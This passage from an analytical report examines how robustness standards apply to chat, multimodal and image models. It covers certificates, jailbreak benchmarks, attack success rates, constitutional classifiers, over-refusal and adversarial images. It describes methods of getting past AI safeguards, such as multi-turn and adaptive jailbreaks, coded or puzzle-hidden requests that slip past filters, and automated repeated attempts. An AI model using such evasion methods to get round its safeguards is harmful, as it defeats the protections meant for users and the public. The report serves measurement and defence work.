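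where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the proof. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.4, it succeeds only 37% of the time, so voting makes matters slightly worse than using one altered copy.

The guarantee therefore depends on α. To calculate α, the paper assumes that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning it always fails once at least k characters of the added ending have changed. Under this assumption, α is the probability that the random changes alter at least k of those characters. The paper calls the assumption simplifying but supports it with tests on two 2023 models, Vicuna and Llama 2.

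The assumption is plausible for a string of gibberish that a program has tuned character by character, but much less so for a persuasive story in plain English, which is still readable to a model after a few typing errors. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) says that the assumption rarely holds in practice and proposes a probabilistic version that uses data on how often attacks succeed. This is more realistic, but the certificate applies to new attacks only if altering characters affects them in the same way as the measured ones.

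### Certificates from random samples

A tester can also certify an average failure rate instead of a property of every prompt. To do this, the tester draws prompts at random from a probability distribution. The hospital, for example, could pick the drug, the child's weight and the wording at random from three lists. The tester then samples an answer to each prompt, has a judge decide whether it is acceptable, and calculates a confidence interval for the failure probability. The tester can compare this interval with the critical probability in the Part 3 draft.

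Suppose there are no failures in n independent trials. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 3,000 trials with no failures, the bound is 0.0998%. A single failure would raise it to 0.16%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives a bound of 0.12% for 3,000 trials with no failures.

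These figures are correct only if the trials are independent. Ten answers to each of 300 prompts provide less evidence than 3,000 separate trials. If all ten answers to a prompt always succeed or fail together, the tester has in effect run only 300 trials, and the bound is 1%. A judge that misses 30% of failures also raises the bound, from 0.10% to 0.14%. Repeated attempts make a clean result more likely. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing with no failures, but a developer who tests 20 such models has a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

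Even a perfectly executed test is valid only for the distribution the tester sampled. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 always produces a tenfold overdose and the model never fails otherwise. Its average failure rate is 0.001%, well within a bound of 0.1%, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it to trigger the failure every time.

Nazeri and colleagues instead fix a single prompt and calculate a lower bound on how often the model gives a harmful reply to it. Their program searches the tree of possible replies and multiplies the token probabilities along each branch. Suppose a reply is already harmful after four tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The product is 0.0009, so the model gives a harmful reply at least 0.09% of the time, whatever follows those four tokens. Finding more harmful branches can only raise this bound. The bound needs no confidence level, but calculating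 it requires the token probabilities and a judge that is right about the branches it flags. A developer can use the bound to prove that a model exceeds a limit on harmful replies, but not that it stays within one.

Certificates of this kind also depend on settings such as temperature. In one of Nazeri and colleagues' examples, sampling produced no harmful replies at a temperature of 0.7 and four at a temperature of 1.

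### What the impossibility results rule out

Other researchers have tried to prove that some guarantees are impossible. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) considers models in which training has made an unwanted behaviour rare but has not removed it. In the paper's mathematical framework, some prompts can still trigger the behaviour, and longer prompts can do so with higher probability.

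A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model acts like a mixture of two writers, a careful one with a weight of 99.9% and a reckless one with a weight of 0.1%. Suppose also that the reckless writer is twice as likely as the careful one to produce each sentence of the prompt. Each sentence then doubles the odds that the model will continue in the reckless style, and after ten sentences those odds have risen from 1 to 999 to about even.

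The theorem rules out a guarantee over prompts of every length for a model that fits the framework and has only had the behaviour suppressed. It doesn't rule out guarantees over short prompts, since the trigger may need to be longer. It also doesn't show that an attacker can find the trigger easily, or that a separate filter would fail to block it.

Filters also have limits. *LLM Censorship* (2023) distinguishes rules about an output's meaning from rules about its form, and argues that the first kind is impossible to enforce because models can follow instructions about how to express an answer. For example, a user could ask for a prohibited answer in a private code that the filter cannot read. The paper also shows that whether an output is permissible can be undecidable, meaning that no program can give the right verdict in every case. A user can also ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations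 and assemble them into something prohibited.

These arguments rule out a filter that correctly judges the meaning of every possible output. But a filter can still err on the side of caution by rejecting everything it cannot read, including all coded text and unfamiliar programs, although it will then reject some harmless work. This does not prevent a user from assembling something harmful from replies that are each acceptable on their own. A certificate for single replies therefore guarantees little about what a user can achieve with a hundred of them.

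*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) finds computational barriers to filtering both prompts and replies when the filter is separate from the model and has no access to its internal workings. This result relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, which hold that certain problems take an impractical amount of computing to solve. An attacker could, for example, get a request past a small, fast filter by hiding it in a puzzle that a much more powerful model has enough computing power to solve and the filter does not.

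The paper concludes that developers cannot make a model safe by leaving judgement to outside filters. That follows if "safe" means a guarantee against every attacker, but filters may still be useful against ordinary attackers, and a developer may still be able to build a reliable one for a narrow product. A filter with as much computing power as the model might also solve the puzzle, but it would make every request far more expensive.

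The three results don't apply in the same way to the insurer's letter sorter, because its software can return only six labels. No letter, however long or cleverly encoded, can make it print instructions for a weapon. This guarantee requires no analysis of the network's weights, but it doesn't show that the sorter will choose the right label.

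## Are jailbreaks robustness failures, and how are they measured?

An open chat model can produce any text its vocabulary allows, so only safeguards such as refusal training and filters keep it from giving prohibited replies. A jailbreak gets past these safeguards. In the Part 3 draft, ISO/IEC designed the measure for deliberate attacks around classifiers, and jailbreaks differ from the attacks it covers.

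### Jailbreaks and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network err. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes the standard test, which uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 of its 255 steps. A frog still looks like a frog after such a change, so any other label is a mistake. Jailbreaks differ from this test in what the attacker changes, how much they may change it, and how clearly an output counts as a mistake.

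| | Adversarial image | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | At most 8 of 255 steps per pixel value | No fixed limit, so the attacker may add pages of text or rewrite the whole prompt |
| Meaning | The same to a human viewer | The attacker wants the same thing, but the text may look like a different request |
| Who defines the error | Anyone who can recognise a frog | The developer, through its usage policy |
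| What limits the attacker | The ε that the tester chose | Time, money, skill and the risk of losing the account |

Part 3's measure is the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation. A tester can adapt it to jailbreaks by having a judge model classify replies as permitted or prohibited. The limit on the perturbation is harder to adapt. The tester could limit attackers to 20 added tokens, as the erase-and-check proof does, but most jailbreaks change far more, so a model could pass the test and still fail against an attacker who writes a longer prompt.

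### The case for calling them robustness failures

Refusing certain requests is part of a chat model's performance, so a model that stops refusing when the prompt changes is not robust in ISO/IEC's sense. Suppose a hospital's model refuses when a visitor asks for another patient's records, but reveals them when the visitor puts the same question inside a long piece of fiction. The acceptable-output set is the same for both prompts, because no acceptable reply contains the records. The fictional version is a variant for which the probability of an acceptable reply falls below the required 1 − δ. Talluri takes a similar view and puts attacks on language models in the same testing framework as attacks on image classifiers.

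On this view, a prohibited reply counts as a robustness failure only if the model would have refused the plain request. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that some models answer certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Those replies show a gap in the models' safeguards, but they would not count as robustness failures because no perturbation caused them.

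### The case for calling them security or policy failures

The text of a prompt does not always determine whether a model should answer it. A company's security staff and a thief might ask about a flaw in the company's software in exactly the same words. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (a developer's published account of how it tested a model), the company trained the model to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. The set of acceptable outputs for the same prompt can therefore depend on the account. Developers also write different policies, so a reply that counts as a successful attack on one model may be acceptable from another.

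Attackers also differ from the conditions that robustness tests usually cover, such as fog, because an attacker who fails can try something else. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) decline to present the jailbreak benchmark in *AILuminate Security* as an assessment of risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. They quote a draft revision of ISO/IEC 22989, the standard on AI terminology: "Jailbreaks cannot be prevented entirely, but their occurrence and consequences can be reduced." The draft treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection carried out by the user.

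Testers have also begun to handle jailbreaks like other security flaws. Goel and colleagues disclosed their attacks only to the owners of the systems they tested, so that the owners could fix the problems first. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published work on adapting the usual procedures for disclosing software flaws so that they cover flaws in AI safeguards.

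The two views lead to different tests. If jailbreaks are robustness failures, a tester can apply a fixed collection of known attacks, measure the drop in performance and compare it with a threshold. If they are security failures, the tester has to search for new attacks and report how much effort the search took. A requirement based only on known attacks would be too easy to meet, because a developer could train a model to refuse those attacks and leave it vulnerable to others. Models would be difficult to compare if the requirement relied only on searches, because the result depends on who does the searching.

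### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate can be either the share of attempts that yield a prohibited output or the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a tester makes 50 attempts at each of 100 prohibited requests. If 40 of the 5,000 attempts succeed, spread across eight requests, the success rate is 0.8% per attempt and 8% per request.

The rate also depends on which requests the tester includes. If the model would have answered 5 of the 100 requests without any attack, those 5 inflate the rate, so the tester should first send every request in its plain form. A set made up mostly of requests for insults will also usually give a higher rate than one about biological weapons, because developers defend more heavily against weapons requests.

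Errors by the judge model matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 attempts succeed, a true rate of 0.1%. If the judge flags all 10 but also flags 1% of the harmless replies, it reports about 110 successes, and the measured rate is 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (Franco, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's models with four families of automated attack, making hundreds of thousands of attempts with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three judge models then reviewed every apparent success, and an attempt counted only if at least two of them confirmed it. This review removes false alarms, but it cannot recover successes that the first check missed.

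Both models in Franco's tests resisted most of the attacks. Attacks that adapted to the defence caused most of the failures, while fixed disguises almost never worked. Talluri describes how adaptive attacks have also defeated many published defences. Franco concludes that even the best models are "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

The number of turns in the conversation can also change the result. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared attacks that used a single message with attacks that used several. With several messages, the success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% against Gemini 3 Pro, but fell by 34.74 percentage points against Amazon's Nova Lite. The two rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the 15 models, so single-message tests are a poor guide to how a model behaves in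 a longer conversation.

### Repeated attempts

A success rate per attempt can look reassuring until somebody tries many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. The table also shows the effect of making the model ten times harder to break.

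| Attempts | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A tenfold improvement means only that an attacker needs ten times as many attempts, which may take little effort if a program sends them. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, an article in The Indian Express, describes how testers at the AI Security Institute used software to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot until it complied. A certified average failure rate below 0.1% would therefore offer little protection against such an attacker.

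The formula is only a guide, however, because real attempts are not independent. Suppose the average success rate is 0.1% because one wording in 100 works a tenth of the time and the other 99 never work. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 1,000 times has about a 1% chance of success, which is the chance of having picked the wording that works. If the attacker instead picks a new wording at random for each attempt, the chance is 63%, as the formula predicts.

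Attackers also learn from refusals, which raises their chances on later attempts. But the developer may notice a run of suspicious prompts and close the account or make the model more cautious, which lowers those chances. Once an attacker has found a jailbreak that works on many requests, the next request may need only one attempt. A tester should therefore report the success rates measured after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts instead of calculating the later rates from the first.

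### The MLCommons benchmark

Goel and colleagues' benchmark comes closest to Part 3's method. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops tests for AI systems, published it as a draft, version 0.5, in October 2025. The testers took 1,200 English prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, hate and privacy, and sent them unaltered to 39 text models with publicly available weights. They then applied a set of known jailbreak techniques to every prompt and sent the results to the same models. One judge model assessed all the replies. The main result is

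Resilience Gap = share of safe replies to ordinary prompts − share of safe replies under attack.

On average, the share of safe replies fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, a gap of about 19.8 percentage points. (The paper calls this a reduction of 19.81%, but relative to the starting figure it is about 25%.) This gap is calculated the same way as Part 3's drop in performance, with attacks as the unexpected condition. Goel and colleagues also suggest that each organisation set a maximum gap for every hazard before releasing a model, much as ISO/IEC requires a threshold in advance.

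The benchmark converts the scores into five grades, from Poor to Excellent, by comparing each model with a reference model. On MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* results page, a model is graded Good if between 7.7% and 23.1% of its replies are unsafe, and Poor if 46.3% or more are. Under attack, 35 of the 39 models dropped in grade, 29 by one grade and 6 by two.

A small gap does not always mean a model is safe. For sexual content, the share of safe replies fell by only 6.4 points, from 59.3% to 52.9%. This was the smallest drop of any hazard, but 52.9% was also the lowest share under attack. A model that gives unsafe replies half the time, with or without an attack, would have a gap of zero. MLCommons therefore reports both scores as well as the gap.

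The average also understates the effect of the strongest attacks. The benchmark weights every technique equally, although two had a large effect on the overall score and another had almost none. Suppose two techniques each lower a model's share of safe replies by 50 points and eight others do nothing. The average gap is 10 points, but a real attacker would use one of the two that work. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend critically on the choice of techniques and that weak ones reduce the measured effect.

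The judge model also makes the results less certain. The testers checked it on 921 labelled examples after applying the attack techniques to them. It passed 17.1% of the unsafe replies and rejected 29.7% of the safe ones. At those error rates, a model that gave only safe replies would score 70.3%, yet the average score for ordinary prompts was 79.89%. Either the judge rejected fewer safe replies when there was no attack, or the labelled examples were harder than the benchmark. In the first case, part of the 19.8-point gap comes from the judge. Goel and colleagues consider the judge too inaccurate for a finished benchmark, but argue that it is consistent enough to grade models against a reference.

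A follow-up by MLCommons (2026) sets out a method for building such benchmarks but reports no new scores. It sorts attacks by how they work and assigns each to exactly one category, so that two organisations can test the same range. It also recommends checking the judge separately on each family of attacks, because an average can hide poor performance on one family.

### Time and money needed to find a jailbreak

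The AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of malicious requests to a given model. According to its December 2025 report, they had found one in every system they had tested. The report compares two systems released six months apart. The experts broke the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. They needed more than 7 hours for the second and had to develop a new attack. That is about 40 times as much effort, although both jailbreaks worked similarly well.

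The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the subject of the request. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of simulated attackers, says in *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A single figure for the whole model would therefore be misleading.

More capable models were not much harder to attack. In data from a public competition, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks. The institute attributes most of the difference between models to the effort companies put into safeguards.

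Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on one team's skill and on what that team learned from earlier models. It can also fall abruptly, since a jailbreak that took experts seven hours to develop may take someone else a few minutes to copy once it is public. The figure therefore measures the first attacker's effort, and a developer who relies on it needs a way to detect and fix jailbreaks quickly.

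FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures jailbreaking effort in money. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four models with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. It counted an attack as universal if the attack worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of these domains. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided attacks. The results were as follows:

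| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The difference between the models is far too large to be due to chance. The cost estimates are less certain because they assume an attacker with little expertise who uses FAR.AI's software. For the two strongest models, the search found nothing, so the figure is only a lower bound. FAR.AI says that the result is not a certificate of safety and that it tested a selection of attacks. Other methods may do better. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

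Claude Fable 5 withstood every attack in FAR.AI's search, yet Franco calls it one of two reliably breakable models. Both findings can be true because a model can answer some harmful requests without any single attack working on most of them. Franco counted each harmful request that an attack could get answered, and his attacks could adapt to each request. FAR.AI counted only attacks that worked on more than three-quarters of a domain. Which result matters more depends on the harm. One prohibited answer may be enough for a fraudster, but someone trying to build a weapon would need many.

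### Jailbreak results in system cards

Developers publish their own measurements, usually without the prompts. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders cannot tell how hard the prompts were or how many of the requests that each model did not refuse led to useful help.

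GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of these prompts, but it is one of the two models in which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. The two tests used different requests and different definitions of success. OpenAI also runs classifiers alongside its models to detect misuse, and the refusal figures are probably for the model without them. Testers therefore have to state whether they attacked the model alone or the whole system.

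OpenAI also reports effort, but its own effort as the defender. For GPT-5.6, it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The company reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a countermeasure and tests again. For GPT-6 Astra, it also reran jailbreaks from earlier test periods to check that old weaknesses had not returned. This is good security practice, but a large search by the developer does not show how much effort an outsider would need to find a jailbreak it missed.

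### Constitutional classifiers

The AI Security Institute credits part of the recent progress to additional layers of defence, including Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. Anthropic has a language model write many example prompts and replies for each kind, then trains two classifiers on them. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it, so the system can stop the reply partway through.

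Anthropic described its first tests in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). People spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version of the classifiers, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that made the model answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a less restrictive one. In an automated test, 4.4% of 10,000 jailbreak prompts got past the new version, compared with 86% for a model without classifiers.

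The 3,000 hours are evidence only about the early version, because Anthropic changed the system afterwards. People attacked the new version in a public challenge in February 2025. The classifiers made attacks much harder, but four participants still got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### Over-refusal

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate and a Resilience Gap of zero. Any evaluation of safeguards therefore also needs to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the system rejects. Anthropic's less restrictive classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic.

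A filter that wrongly rejects a small percentage of harmless requests can still affect many people. Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day, along with 100 requests for help with a weapon. If its filter rejects 0.38% of the harmless requests and 95 of the dangerous ones, it rejects 38,000 harmless requests, or 400 for each dangerous one it stops. If it rejects 0.05% of the harmless requests and still stops 95 dangerous ones, it rejects 5,000 harmless requests, or about 53 for each dangerous one.

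Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the subject. The AI Security Institute points out that a category of misuse with few harmless applications may be easier to defend without obstructing legitimate work. Cybersecurity is harder because people who repair software ask many of the same questions as people who attack it. OpenAI argues that broad access to GPT-5.6 helps defenders find and fix flaws. An organisation that applied Part 3 to safeguards would therefore need two thresholds for each category, one for successful attacks and one for wrongly refused requests.

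The harmless requests in the test should resemble prohibited ones, like the question about how to kill a Python process, since almost any filter will let through a request for a pancake recipe. The tester also has to measure both figures on the same version of the system with the same settings, because a developer can improve either one by moving the filter's cut-off, which worsens the other.

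## Do the standards fit image generators and multimodal models better?

The standards' method suits pictures better than words because pictures consist of numbers, but this only helps when the picture is the input. A multimodal model, which handles more than one kind of data, can take an X-ray as input and produce a written report. An image generator takes a prompt as input and produces a picture.

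### Pictures as input, text as output

A tester can show a multimodal model a photograph, ask a fixed question, and define an epsilon-ball around the photograph exactly as for a classifier. If ε lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, a person would barely notice the changes, so the right answer almost always stays the same. No measure of distance between texts has a threshold that preserves the right answer this reliably. The model replies in free text, so the tester still needs a set of acceptable outputs or a judge model.

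The numerical scale also helps attackers. An attacker with access to the model's weights can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel value would affect the probability of a chosen reply, then adjust all the values together. With text, the attacker has to search among replacement words instead.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, compared image attacks with text attacks. Altered images made all four small multimodal models tested produce abusive phrases every time. Two text attacks, which could change up to 30 tokens, succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, a chat model. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers tried the attacks on test cases known to have solutions. The better attack solved only 11% of the basic version, so its failures against Vicuna were weak evidence of robustness.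 The image attacks started from random noise and had no limit on ε, so they did not test robustness within an epsilon-ball, although the changes turned out to be small.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, did set a limit. They attacked LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, and varied its vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. Adversarial training, or training on attacked pictures, can make an encoder more robust. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of questions about pictures.

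| Version of the model | Unaltered pictures | ε = 8 steps | ε = 8 steps, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 54.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary encoder, hardened afterwards | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Encoder hardened during its original training | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of the rest of the model | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

Even the best version lost 19 points to changes that people would hardly see, and a stronger attack might lower its score further. With an ordinary encoder, adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures to 36.5%, and the stronger attack still brought accuracy down to zero.

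Newer commercial models are vulnerable too. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 66.7% across five of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A certificate for free-text replies

Randomised smoothing can provide a guarantee within the ball, but it needs a fixed list of labels to vote on. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) get the labels from a judge model. The judge sorts the model's replies to the noisy copies either into "harmful" and "harmless" or into groups of replies with the same meaning, and the largest group is the result. With two groups, the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower bound on the largest group's share and σ is again the standard deviation of the noise.

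With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.90, the radius is 0.32, as it was for the photograph of a car. Malik and colleagues allowed much larger changes. Moving every value in a 224 by 224 photograph by 8 steps shifts the picture by a distance of about 12, or 38 times the radius. More noise would widen the radius but hide more of the picture. The certificate also covers only the majority verdict, so at p = 0.90 up to one noisy copy in ten may still lead to a harmful reply.

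Seferis and colleagues prove that the radius remains valid if the judge is wrong less than half the time. However, the proof assumes that the judge is equally likely to mislabel harmful and harmless replies. If 45% of the replies are harmless and the judge accepts all of them, but also accepts 40% of the harmful ones, its overall error rate is only 22%. Yet it labels 67% of the replies harmless, so the system certifies "harmless" although most replies are harmful.

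### Blur, flips and other damage

Most damage to pictures comes from poor cameras and careless software rather than attackers. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 49 kinds of damage, most at three strengths, to the pictures in two sets of multiple-choice questions. On the more visual set, nine open models lost an average of 1.6 points when the pictures were made much darker, but 8.1 points under the mildest glass blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass. Resampling, which software does when it resizes a picture, and geometric distortion caused the largest losses, up to 34 points.

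Stronger glass blur did less harm than the mildest setting. A tester who follows the Part 3 draft and documents the intensity of each perturbation therefore cannot test only the strongest setting and assume that milder ones do less harm.

Turning the pictures upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points. Some of that drop may come from the test itself, because a flip can change the correct answer to a question about which object is on top. Testers can easily control the pixels, but they still have to check that the correct answer stays the same.

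A model can also appear robust because it hardly uses the picture. When Saxena and colleagues removed the pictures, accuracy fell by 46.7 points on the visual set but by only 11.9 on a set that required more reasoning. They therefore divide each drop in accuracy by the loss from removing the picture. A 5-point drop is 11% of that loss on the first set and 42% on the second. Removing the picture also gives a rough check of relevance in Part 2's sense, since a model that scores as well without it is basing its answers on something else.

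Accuracy can improve while a model becomes less reliable. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, found that mild damage sometimes raised the accuracy of the 13 models they tested, while the probabilities behind the answers became a worse guide to which were right. A test that measures only the drop in accuracy would miss this.

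### One prompt, many pictures

An image generator takes text as input, so all the difficulties of measuring distance between prompts still apply. The random seed adds another. Yan, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Determinism of Randomness*, report that a new seed can change an image's composition, its quality and how faithfully it follows the prompt. According to *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026), many errors in the number, position and attributes of objects depend on the seed.

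These differences can cancel out in an average. *VisualPrompter* (2025) reports nearly identical benchmark scores for five seeds across more than a thousand prompts. A developer can rely on such an average to compare two models, but a user who generates a single picture may still get a bad one.

Pixel distance between two pictures is a poor guide to whether either follows the prompt. If the prompt is "a red car in the rain", a picture and its mirror image differ in most pixels but follow the prompt equally well. Painting the car blue changes only the car's pixels, but the picture no longer follows the prompt. Fixing the seed makes the comparison even more misleading, because the starting noise influences the layout and colours whatever the prompt asks for. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a lion and a cat generated from the same seed often look alike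 in this way.

As with text, the tester has to compare sets of pictures from each prompt, because a difference between two single pictures could come from ordinary output variation rather than the prompt.

### ProTIP

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ProTIP*, built a test on this principle. They define the robustness of a generator at a prompt x as the probability that a random small change to the prompt leaves the distribution of its pictures unchanged:

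R(x) = Σ Pr(x′) I(x′).

The sum runs over the altered prompts x′ that remain similar enough to x. Pr(x′) is the probability of drawing x′, and I(x′) is 1 if the pictures have the same distribution as before and 0 otherwise. The tester sets a target in advance, such as R(x) ≥ 0.8 with 95% confidence. The program then works as follows:

1. It alters 10% of the words by inserting, replacing, swapping or deleting letters, or by imitating a slip on the keyboard. It keeps the result only if its embedding is close to that of the original.
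2. It generates about 12 pictures from each version of the prompt. CLIP, a pair of networks that gives matching texts and pictures similar embeddings, scores every picture against the original prompt. The score is 100 times the cosine between the two embeddings, or zero if the cosine is negative.
3. It divides the fall in the average score by its standard error. Above 2.18, it counts the alteration as harmful. Below −0.15, it counts it as harmless. In between, it generates more pictures and tests again with adjusted limits, up to five times and about 59 pictures per version.
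4. It repeats this with new alterations until the lower bound on R(x) reaches the target, which is a pass, or the budget runs out, which is a fail.

Stopping early saves a lot of computation. For one prompt, the program classified 347 of 400 alterations as harmless, 246 of them at the first stage.

Zhang and colleagues tested versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. In their main example, version 1.5 met the 0.8 target when 10% of the words in the prompt contained errors, but not when 20% did. Version 1.4 was less robust. Spell-checking the prompt beforehand improved the results. These models are now old, and the researchers left out commercial ones because the test requires many images.

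The reported passes are doubtful, however. After n alterations, the program subtracts a margin from the measured share of harmless ones. For confidence 1 − σ (σ is no longer the noise level here), the margin is

√[(0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/σ)/1.8) / n].

At n = 100 and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.24, so even if all 100 alterations are harmless, they show only that R(x) is at least 0.76. The paper reports passes at 0.8 after 70 to 100 alterations, which the formula does not allow at any confidence level. The appendix uses base-10 logarithms, which would reduce the margin to 0.16, but the inequality requires natural logarithms. The experiments may contain the same error. With natural logarithms, a pass at 95% confidence needs at least 146 alterations, even if all of them are harmless.

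The test for each alteration is also lenient. It has a 30% chance of missing a fall of half a standard deviation in the CLIP score, and any fall it misses counts as harmless. Like other tests that only compare two versions, it can pass a generator that is usually wrong.

Still, ProTIP resembles a Part 3 assessment more closely than most tests of generators do. It describes its perturbations exactly, sets the threshold beforehand and compares distributions instead of single outputs. A developer could correct the margin and replace the CLIP score without changing the rest.

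### Scores for following the prompt

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) sorts the available scores into three families. The first compares embeddings, as the CLIP score does. The second, which includes VQAScore, turns the prompt into questions that a model answers from the picture. The third rates only image quality, so a beautiful picture of a boat can score well even if the prompt was for a car.

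How well automatic scores for generated images agree with human ratings varies widely. In *DEPICT* (2026), the correlation between VQAScore and human ratings ranges from about 0.41 to 0.70, depending on the test set, the model that answers the questions and the measure of correlation. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 0.71 for a judge model that rated how well 120 pictures followed their prompts. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), which uses prompts about different cultures, the best automatic score had a correlation of only 0.31 with people's overall ratings. But people's ratings had a correlation of only 0.42 with one another, and a better judge model can't fix that disagreement.

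The scores differ more when prompts are more specific. *GenExam* (2025) tested image generators on diagrams like those a student might draw in an exam. The CLIP score and VQAScore failed to capture whether the diagrams were correct, while GPT-5, judging with a marking scheme, agreed well with experts. For prompts about spatial arrangement, *GenSpace* (2025) reports that a purpose-built checker matched human labels 76% of the time, compared with 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison put Gemini at a disadvantage because any score from 1 to 99 counted as "partially correct", so a score of 95 for a correct picture was marked wrong.

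To use a threshold on failed tests, a tester also needs to know, for the kind of prompt in question, how often the judge passes bad pictures and how often it fails good ones. A correlation doesn't provide these rates. Narrow questions such as "Are there three dice?" make them easier to measure.

### Filters and removed concepts

Developers filter prompts and outputs to stop image generators from making prohibited pictures, but altered prompts can still get past the filters. *TYPO* (2026) reports attack success rates above 90%, apparently counted per request, against four commercial generators.

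A developer can also change the weights so that the model no longer draws a particular concept, such as nudity. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) argues that current methods mainly break the link between the words and the picture and do not fully erase the concept. The model may still draw it when the request is made another way, so a test that uses only the concept's name will overstate how well the removal worked.

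*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) uses a broader test, with paraphrases, neighbouring concepts and deliberate attacks. It also checks whether the altered model can still draw harmless subjects, such as "a photo of a person". Under Part 3, a developer could set one threshold for prohibited pictures and another for the loss of quality on harmless prompts, as a chat model needs separate limits for jailbreaks and over-refusal.

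### Which clauses fit

The standards fit best when a model takes an image and returns a label. If the insurer gave a multimodal model photographs of damaged cars, and the insurer's software accepted only "minor", "major" or "write-off" as answers, the model would be an image classifier and the tester could use the clauses as written. Each departure from this setup makes a clause harder to apply.

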